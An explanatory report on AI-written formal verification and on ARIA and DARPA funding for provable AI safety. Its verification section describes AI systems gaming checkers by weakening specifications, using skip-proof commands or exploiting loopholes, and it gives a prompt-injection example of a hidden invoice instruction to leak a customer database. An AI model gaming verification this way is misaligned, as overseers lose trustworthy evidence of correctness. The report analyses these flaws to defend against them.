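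The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, too much for anyone to read in full, so confidence in them has to come from the checker. Checkers can handle proofs of this size. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean's developers confirmed the roughly 17-million-line AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after it was announced.

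AI has also cut the cost of harder verification work. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that an AI tool from American university researchers verified the Signal messaging app's protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar job had taken three specialists five months. The AI's task may have been easier if the specialists had already worked out what to prove.

Even an unfinished proof can be useful, because stating exactly what a program does tends to expose mistakes. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. He asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formally describe one of Anthropic's software kits, and a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, but they warn that this kind of work doesn't show that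 the code is correct.

### A valid proof of a bad specification

Suppose an engineer wants a verified program that sorts lists of numbers. She writes the specification "for every input, the output is in ascending order". The AI supplies a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list.

The proof is short. A list is in ascending order if no number in it is larger than the next one. An empty list contains no numbers, so it meets this condition. The checker correctly accepts the proof, even though the program is useless.

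The engineer can add requirements, but the obvious ones leave loopholes:

| Specification | A program that meets it | Output for 3, 1, 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The output is in ascending order | Always return an empty list | Nothing |
| It is also as long as the input | Return the right number of zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains only numbers from the input | Repeat the first number | 3, 3, 3 |
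| It is in ascending order and contains each number exactly as often as the input does | Sort the list | 1, 2, 3 |

The last specification does describe sorting, but a program could meet it and still take a century to finish. Most people would notice these loopholes because they know what a sorted list looks like. Gaps are much harder to notice in a specification for a login server, which must handle interrupted connections, expired passwords and several users at once.

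A specification can also fail because it assumes something impossible. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI that had to translate the statement "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x + 2) = 51" into Lean. The statement is false, since 3^(x + 2) is 9 × 5 = 45. But the AI declared *x* to be a whole number, and no whole number makes 3^x equal 5, so the translated statement has a valid proof only because it never applies. Similarly, any program meets a specification that begins "if the message is shorter than 10 bytes and longer than 20".

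These mistakes are common when AI writes the formal statements. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent produced statements that Lean could process for 89.5% of a set of graduate-level problems but captured the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. In another study, AI-written specifications for Rust programs accepted some wrong outputs and rejected some correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

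Rewarding an AI whenever the checker accepts its proof may make this worse, because the AI can earn the reward by weakening the specification. People can prevent that by finalizing the specification before the AI starts work, but the AI may still find a loophole in it, as it did with the empty list.

Software can easily detect some loopholes. Dafny, for example, has commands that make the checker accept a statement without proof, which an AI could use to skip the difficult part. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes how AxDafny, a system in which AI writes verified Dafny code, looks for such commands and for requirements that are missing or always true. Engineers can also test a specification by giving it wrong answers. A sorting specification that accepts 0, 0, 0 as the output for 3, 1, 2 needs more work.

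A good specification also doesn't help if the proof is about the wrong program. AI often reads a program, writes a simplified description of it in a language suited to proofs, and proves things about the description. Tolmach and Klaus report a test in which researchers asked Claude to describe part of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude essentially reproduced the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. This description passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's own code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the real software.

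Tolmach and Klaus would rather have software translate the code by fixed rules, because engineers can verify the rules or at least correct a faulty one everywhere at once. An easier check is to run the description and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of the problem by working on the libraries' compiled code, which is what the processor runs.

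AI has greatly reduced the work of writing proofs, but people still have to decide what to prove, and this now limits how much software they can secure. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who lead the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that developers who let AI write their specifications may feel safer than they are.

### ARIA's eight projects

ARIA offered £20m in its call and planned to pay three to six blue teams £2.5–3.5m each to build and verify software, and one red team £2–3m to attack it. By December 2026, ARIA was backing eight projects with £22m, an average of £2.75m. Its programme page lists two of the targets: containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. It doesn't list the teams, what they will prove or how the money is divided.

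The call does include examples of suitable targets, with the property that a team would prove. The funded teams didn't have to choose from these, but they show how precise ARIA wanted the claims to be:

| Target | What the proof would show | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software that confines AI agents | An agent can use only the files, tools and connections it has permission for | Whether it uses them well |
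| The output path of an AI system | Every output goes through all the required checks | Whether the checks give the right answer |
| SSH server, for logging in to computers remotely | No message can corrupt memory or skip a login step | Whether the encryption functions and operating system are correct |
| TLS server, for encrypted web connections | No one can skip authentication or force weaker encryption | Whether the hardware and operating system are secure |
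| Access control for a private network | Only authorised devices can find and reach protected machines | Whether the organisation gave the right people an identity |
| Proof checker | It accepts a proof only if the theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the theorem is the one people need |

An AI agent that handles a company's invoices might be able to read the invoice folder and draft payments for a person to approve. An attacker could send an invoice with a hidden instruction to email out the customer database. If the agent has no permission to open the database or send email, the verified software blocks the attempt, no matter how thoroughly the attacker has fooled the agent. But the agent could still draft a payment to the attacker, because its job requires that permission.

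This is the closest the new programme comes to ARIA's original gatekeeper, but the guarantee is much weaker, because it limits what the agent can access and doesn't show that its actions are safe.

### Build, attack and review

The projects run in eight-week cycles. A blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks. A red team, which must come from a different organisation, watches during this time and has access to all the blue team's work. The red team then attacks the component for a week and reports what it tried. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA.

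ARIA planned to start the first cycle on 1 September 2026, so it should have ended in late October. ARIA's programme and funding pages had no results from it by early December. Some projects may have started later, because ARIA now reviews applications in quarterly batches. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October as one deadline.

Work is due to end in November 2027, which leaves time for at most eight cycles. Short cycles make sense because AI is improving so quickly that a target chosen a year ahead might be too easy. But a week is a short time to attack a complicated system, especially as ARIA expected the red team to handle three to five blue teams at once. An attacker with more time might still break a system that the red team could not.

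ARIA expects each blue team to have only two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over eight cycles that comes to as much as £1.6m, or about half of a typical grant. Most of the cost of seL4, by contrast, was for years of expert labour.

Teams keep the rights to their software but must publish all their specifications and proofs, so outsiders will be able to look for loopholes. That matters more than ARIA's verdict on whether a project succeeded.

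### What the proofs leave out

ARIA's idea of pure cyber excludes several common ways to attack a company:

- deceiving its staff
- exploiting badly configured systems
- tampering with software or equipment before it arrives
- measuring physical effects, such as a chip's power use

ARIA estimates that "pure cyber" accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost could remain even if every program were free of exploitable bugs. Attackers who can no longer break the software might also put more effort into deceiving people. ARIA responds that defenders who spend less time on bugs can spend more on other threats. This is probably true, but it won't fully solve these problems.

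Hardware can undermine a proof too. Suppose a program compares a password with the correct one letter by letter and stops at the first mistake. An engineer could prove that it accepts only the correct password. But the program takes slightly longer to reject a guess with the right first letter, so an attacker who can measure that delay can work out the password one letter at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 209 billion.

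To rule this out, the specification has to cover the program's running time as well as its answer, and the proof has to cover the instructions that the processor runs. Even if the source code makes every comparison take equally long, the compiler could optimize it by adding an early stop. A proof about the source code would not cover that change.

This is why ARIA wants proofs to extend from source code down to the compiled program, the processor's instructions and eventually the chip design. Each step removes some places an attacker could exploit. CompCert closed the gap between source code and compiled code for C programs, and Anthropic's proofs avoid it by starting from the compiled code.

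The lower levels are harder. Manufacturers often describe a processor's behaviour only in documents hundreds of pages long, and two chips may implement the same ambiguous sentence differently. Before anyone can prove that a program runs safely on a chip, someone has to turn the chip's documentation into mathematics.

The proof checker is another possible target. An AI that tries millions of times to get proofs accepted may stumble on a bug that lets a false one through. As the Hindustan Times article mentions, Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written its core in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. A verified checker would be better still, and one already exists for HOL Light, an older proof system with a simpler logic than Lean's.

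Red teams can find mistakes that more proofs would miss, because they don't have to accept the blue team's assumptions. A red team might notice that the specification doesn't mention expired passwords, or that the component relies on a clock that an attacker can change. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, said in Inc. Russia that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found further flaws in the verified code.

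ARIA's red team tests a component as the blue team sets it up. If a hospital later installs a verified SSH server and leaves the administrator's password as "admin", the server will let in anyone who types it, even though the software works as specified. The blue team could reduce the risk by making the server refuse weak passwords and proving that it always does. But no proof about the server can stop an administrator from giving a strong password to an impostor over the phone.

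Companies also have to adopt the verified software and keep it up to date. Apple has verified a library of encryption functions, but Inc. Russia reports that Apple is cautious about updating it because the audits take so long. AI could shorten that delay by redoing the proofs after every change. But when a change adds a feature, someone still has to work out what the feature must never do.

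## What do the funding choices reveal about official confidence?

The funding choices suggest that both agencies are confident in proofs about software but much less confident in neurosymbolic AI, or in guarantees for AI that controls physical systems. DARPA has again funded work that combines learning with reasoning, but only through small grants that start with feasibility studies. ARIA cancelled the work that would have tested its original plan. No government department is known to use a system from either programme.

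### What a grant can show

Suppose an agency can spend $50m on an idea that would be worth $1bn if it worked. The agency breaks even at a 5% chance of success, so a manager who thinks the idea has a 90% chance of failing should still fund it. Outsiders who see the award learn only that somebody thought the chance of success was above about 5%.

DARPA describes its smallest grants, called seedlings, as moving ideas from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". ANSR received a stronger endorsement as a multi-year programme, the kind DARPA uses to bring a technology to the point where the military could use it.

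A grant also doesn't show whether the funder thinks a problem is important or thinks it is solvable. For its *Expert Survey*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate parts of a list of 105 research areas separately for importance and tractability. An agency set up to fund long shots may well choose areas that would score high on importance and low on tractability.

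Decisions made after the first grant are more informative. Suppose one in ten funded ideas will eventually work. The agency renews 90% of the ideas that will work and, because early results are hard to read, 40% of those that won't. Of the renewed ideas, 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36), or 20%, will work. Now suppose another department, which would have to rely on the product, adopts half of the renewed ideas that will work and 2% of those that won't. Of the adopted ideas, 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.016), or 86%, will work.

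These numbers are invented, but adoption should generally count for more than renewal, because a bad idea is less likely to be adopted. A rule that requires a technology, or a contract to buy it, would also count for more than renewal. Cuts are informative only if one knows the reason for them. An agency might stop paying for something because it failed, or because companies have started doing it without the agency's money.

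### ANSR's budget

Forecast International gives ANSR's funding by year from the budget documents DARPA published in June 2025. The US fiscal year starts in October. If all the teams started in April 2023, as the testers at Johns Hopkins did, the budget years line up with the planned phases like this:

| Fiscal year | Funding | Planned work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $9.6m | First six months in simulators |
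| 2024 | $14m | Remaining year in simulators |
| 2025 | $19m | First year of combining the parts |
| 2026 | $4m (requested) | Last three months of combining the parts, then nine months of live exercises |

The total is $46.6m. SRI's $5.4m is about 12% of that, slightly more than an even share for each of the ten organisations.

The budget doubled between 2023 and 2025, but the first row covers only half a year of work, so the increase is weak evidence of growing confidence. Monthly spending rose by about 20%, from about $1.3m in the simulator phase to about $1.6m in the next year, which is unremarkable when teams start putting their parts together. DARPA's decision to keep paying after the first phase is more informative because it had warned bidders that it might not, although the renewal was planned.

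The drop to $4m is harder to interpret. Divided among ten organisations, it is $400,000 each, which seems very little for live exercises at military sites. DARPA may have planned to keep only a few teams for the last phase, or it may have paid for some of the 2026 work in advance. Forecast International mentions a reshuffle of accounts, but that could explain the drop only if some of the programme's money is now listed under a different heading.

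DARPA also made this request about six months before the live exercises were due to start, so it can't reflect how they went. Congress may have approved a different sum. Still, the request suggests that DARPA had no plans in mid-2025 to expand ANSR.

The reshuffle shows that budget lines can be misleading. ANSR used to belong to an account that had $365m in 2025, described in HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology*. DARPA requested nothing for that account in 2026 because it had moved the programmes elsewhere. HigherGov's *Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics* describes one of the new accounts, which still includes assured neurosymbolic reasoning.

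### Small sums by Pentagon standards

ANSR was a small part of DARPA's work. In fiscal 2024 it received $14m, about 0.3% of the $4.38bn the agency requested in total, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Seeks Increased Funding For X-Planes In 2024*.

The idea behind ANSR has received much more money than ANSR itself. In 2017, John Launchbury divided the history of AI into three waves. The first consisted of hand-written rules, and the second consisted of systems that learn statistical patterns from data. In the third, which he thought was still to come, machines would adapt and reason through problems they hadn't seen before. The next year, DARPA committed $2bn to a campaign called AI Next, partly to develop such systems.

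Vincent Carchidi, an analyst at Forecast International, argues that programmes like ANSR show DARPA doubts that ever larger neural networks will be enough. He has a point about DARPA, but the wider Pentagon seems willing to buy them. In mid-2025, its AI office gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200m each. Their combined ceiling of $800m is 17 times ANSR's four-year budget.

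The comparison is rough, because a funding ceiling is not the same as actual spending, and the Pentagon was paying for prototypes based on existing products rather than basic research. Still, if funding measured confidence, the US military would have far more confidence in ordinary large models than in neurosymbolic AI.

Carchidi's other explanation seems better. He says DARPA's research on human-machine partnership fills a gap left by companies with other priorities. A public agency has less reason to fund what companies already fund heavily. ANSR's budget may therefore show that DARPA thought neurosymbolic AI was neglected, without showing that it thought the approach was better.

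### Has anyone taken ANSR further?

The closest thing to a follow-up is CLARA, a programme that a different DARPA office opened in early 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes its aim as combining machine learning with automated reasoning, in systems that people can verify and whose logic they can follow. One part of CLARA develops the methods, and the other builds software libraries so that different methods can work together.

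DARPA limits each CLARA award to $2m, according to its official summary of the programme. The limit covers a feasibility study and an optional proof of concept, and it includes anything the team contributes. SRI received more than twice that amount from ANSR.

CLARA is good evidence that interest in the idea extends beyond the office that ran ANSR, but weaker evidence that ANSR succeeded. If ANSR had produced a method that clearly worked, one might expect DARPA to pay for a larger version or help a branch of the military adopt it, rather than fund new feasibility studies. However, CLARA is meant to produce more general methods than a surveillance drone needs, and some of those would be untested even if the drone had performed perfectly.

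DARPA's budget also includes work on measuring what generative AI can do and on making battlefield AI robust. These efforts address problems that ANSR left open, since DARPA never settled how to measure trustworthiness, but they don't depend on neurosymbolic methods. An engineer could measure an ordinary neural network's reliability and bound its error rate without adding symbolic components.

In a 2026 call for proposals, DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office asks for "assured" AI that soldiers can trust and understand. It also wants to reduce the risk that machines act against human interests, which was a minor concern in the ANSR call. So DARPA still wants assurance but is open to other ways of achieving it.

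The same is true of AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research at universities. SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security* lists interpretability (working out what happens inside a network), control, and resistance to attack among the program's subjects. The agencies were still collecting ideas from university researchers in June 2026, so AI Forge is better evidence of what they want to know than of which methods they trust.

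None of this amounts to adoption. No branch of the US military is known to fly a drone with ANSR's software, and no known purchasing rule requires neurosymbolic AI. Military users don't always announce the technology they adopt, but DARPA has usually publicised its successes.

### Steadier support for proofs about software

DARPA's support for formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind verification, has lasted much longer. HACMS, the programme that protected the Little Bird helicopter, ended in 2017, but eight years later DARPA was still requesting money for formal methods in its cybersecurity budget. HigherGov's summaries mention formal methods for software assurance and for checking software continuously as it changes, as well as projects to modernise old military software and harden the tools programmers use to build new software.

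These later investments are stronger evidence of official confidence than anything in ANSR's record, because DARPA made them after attackers had failed in a public test. ANSR's renewal followed a schedule set before anyone had results.

It also fits what each kind of proof can cover. A proof needs an exact definition of the error it rules out, which exists for memory errors but not for mistaking a bystander for a fighter. An official could therefore be very confident in verified software and still regard verified perception as a gamble.

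Even here, most of the money is for research. Routinely requiring proofs in contracts for military software would show much more confidence than funding another DARPA programme.

### How ARIA's £59m adds up

ARIA has published the planned size of most parts of Safeguarded AI, though in separate calls. Put together, they look like this:

| Part of the programme | Planned | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
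| Theory | Up to £3.5m for the first year | ARIA funded 22 projects |
| Software and interfaces | £14.2m | Existing contracts continued unchanged |
| Machine learning: writing proposals | Up to £1m | ARIA paid a handful of teams |
| Machine learning: main grant | £18m | ARIA cancelled it and moved the money to tooling |
| Industry: first round | £5.4m | Projects continued to their planned end |
| Industry: second round | Just over £8m | ARIA dropped it |
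| Cybersecurity | Nothing | ARIA is backing eight projects with £22m |

The original plans add up to about £50m. The other £9m had to cover theory after the first year, the six teams working on social and legal questions, and anything else ARIA charged to the programme.

The revised figures total about £64m if one leaves out the cancelled work, counts the £18m as tooling and adds £22m for cybersecurity. That is £5m more than the whole budget, and it doesn't include the social and legal teams or later years of theory.

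The £22m can't have come entirely from the second industrial round, which was worth just over £8m. The simplest explanation is that ARIA used part of the £18m for cybersecurity after all, perhaps because the cybersecurity teams will also produce tools. ARIA may also have spent less than it planned on the original software contracts. The programme page still gives the total as £59m, without a breakdown that would settle the question.

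Funding for cybersecurity could also grow further. ARIA now accepts proposals at any time and expects to fund a few more projects, though it reserves the right to make no awards or close the call early.

### What ARIA cut and what it kept

ARIA cancelled about £26m of planned work, or 44% of the programme's budget. It cancelled the £18m grant first, reasoning that AI companies would soon develop many of the same skills anyway. This cut therefore reflects growing confidence in general AI models more than a loss of confidence in proofs.

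ARIA's decision to drop the second industrial round is more revealing. That round was the part of the programme most likely to put a certified controller into a working power grid or factory, which companies weren't going to do on their own. Dropping it showed that ARIA no longer considered such a demonstration the best use of the programme's remaining time. ARIA still hopes to return to grids and clinical trials, but a stated hope is weaker evidence of confidence than funding.

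The mathematical tooling survived best. Innovate UK Business Connect lists £14.2m for software and interfaces, to fund three to six teams over 27 to 30 months. In spring 2026, ARIA said it would not change the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives. ARIA also funded 22 theory projects, more than the 10 to 16 planned in its original call.

The 2026 thesis is more cautious about the mathematics than the funding choices alone might suggest. ARIA describes tooling as "long-horizon technical bets" that would transform formal methods if they succeeded, and the cybersecurity projects as applications of what AI can already do. So ARIA has divided its money between a safer investment in software proofs and a much riskier one in better foundations. It cut the projects in between, which needed foundations that don't exist yet and had to deliver something to industry by 2027.

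The cybersecurity projects are the most likely to produce clear evidence of confidence from outside ARIA. One target is code that runs on millions of Android devices. If the people who maintain that code accept a verified replacement, that will be stronger evidence of confidence than a grant, because they will be putting their own product at risk. ARIA considers applicants' plans for adoption when it chooses teams and promises to help them find users, but it can't make anyone install the result.

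### Other public money for AI safety

At $1.30 to the pound, ANSR's four years of funding come to about £36m, so Safeguarded AI's funding is about 1.6 times as large.

| Funding | Amount | What it pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | Mathematical tools, proofs about software, earlier industrial research |
| ANSR | $46.6m (about £36m) | Hybrid AI for drones, and evidence that it is safe |
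| The Alignment Project | £27m | Research on making AI act as people intend |
| CLARA | Up to $2m per award | Studies of AI that combines learning and reasoning |

The difference is much greater relative to the agencies' budgets. Ministers proposed to start ARIA with £800m, and Safeguarded AI's budget is 7% of that. ANSR's budget is about 0.3% of what DARPA would spend over four years at the level it requested for 2024. ANSR was therefore one modest programme among hundreds at DARPA, whereas ARIA made guaranteed safety one of its main early commitments.

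The Alignment Project belongs to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. Safeguarded AI has more than twice the project's £27m budget. But the two budgets come from different organisations with different jobs, and nobody in government divided the combined £86m between them, so the difference doesn't show that Britain prefers proofs to other ways of making AI safe. The institute also spends money on testing models, which the £27m doesn't include.

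ARIA also supports the Alignment Project, which is probably the clearest sign that it doesn't regard formal guarantees as a complete answer. Its new plan depends on AI agents behaving reasonably well, so it makes sense for ARIA to help fund research on how to make them do so.

The NSF has also funded work on safety guarantees through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a February 2025 workshop that brought together the programme's researchers and others. It explains that robots and other controlled machines prompted the programme because their safe operation is critical. It describes safety as just as important for chatbots and medical advice but "less well-defined", since its meaning depends on the context.

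DARPA, ARIA and the NSF all started with machines that move or control something, where a requirement like "don't hit the wall" is easy to state. Their shared choice is some evidence that this is the sensible place to begin, but it doesn't support the much broader hope that proofs could make a general-purpose chatbot safe.

### One person's conviction, or an agency's judgement?

Kathleen Fisher started HACMS, later led the DARPA office that issued the ANSR call, and has run ARIA since February 2026. HACMS, ANSR and ARIA's cybersecurity projects may therefore not be fully independent endorsements.

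Her career can't explain all of these funding choices, though. Before she arrived, ARIA chose Safeguarded AI in 2024 and moved the £18m to mathematical tools in late 2025. At DARPA, Launchbury set out his three waves of AI five years before ANSR. Stephen Winchell became DARPA's director in May 2025, and under him the agency has opened CLARA and called for assured AI. An idea that several leaders have supported is more likely to reflect the institution's judgement.

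Because DARPA's managers come up with most of its programmes, the agency may have hired a new manager partly because they already believed in neurosymbolic AI. DARPA would seem to have a lasting interest in the field even if its leaders had no strong opinion and simply kept hiring enthusiasts. Those leaders do check each programme before approving it, but only to decide whether the idea deserves an attempt.

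At ARIA, the programme continued after David Dalrymple stepped down as director, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems, because his successor had already been running it with him. It would be more convincing if a director from outside had examined the same results and kept the same plan. If Fisher did influence the move to cybersecurity, she may be right about it, since her conviction comes from having seen the method work, and that is a better basis than most.

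### Criticism of ARIA's spending

ARIA has more freedom than most public bodies to choose what it funds, so outsiders have reason to look closely at its accounts. Thomas (2026), in a report for the campaign organisation ETC Group, calls ARIA an "elusive" agency. That description fits parts of Safeguarded AI, because the public can find the size of each original call but can't trace how £8m of industrial funding became £22m for cybersecurity.

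Critics also objected in 2026 to ARIA's spending on US firms. This is a weak objection to the programme's original plan, because ARIA reserved the largest grant for a British non-profit and then never awarded it. Many of the theory projects are at universities, including Manchester, Kent and Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. HASH, which leads the best-documented industrial project, is a small start-up.

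ARIA has promised to name the cybersecurity teams in the coming months, so it's too early to say whether the complaint applies to their projects. Some of the money will probably reach American companies anyway, because computing could take up more than half of an average award and several of the leading AI models come from the US. This may be unavoidable for a programme that funds the use of AI to write proofs, and keeping the money out of American companies would be a poor reason to use a weaker model.
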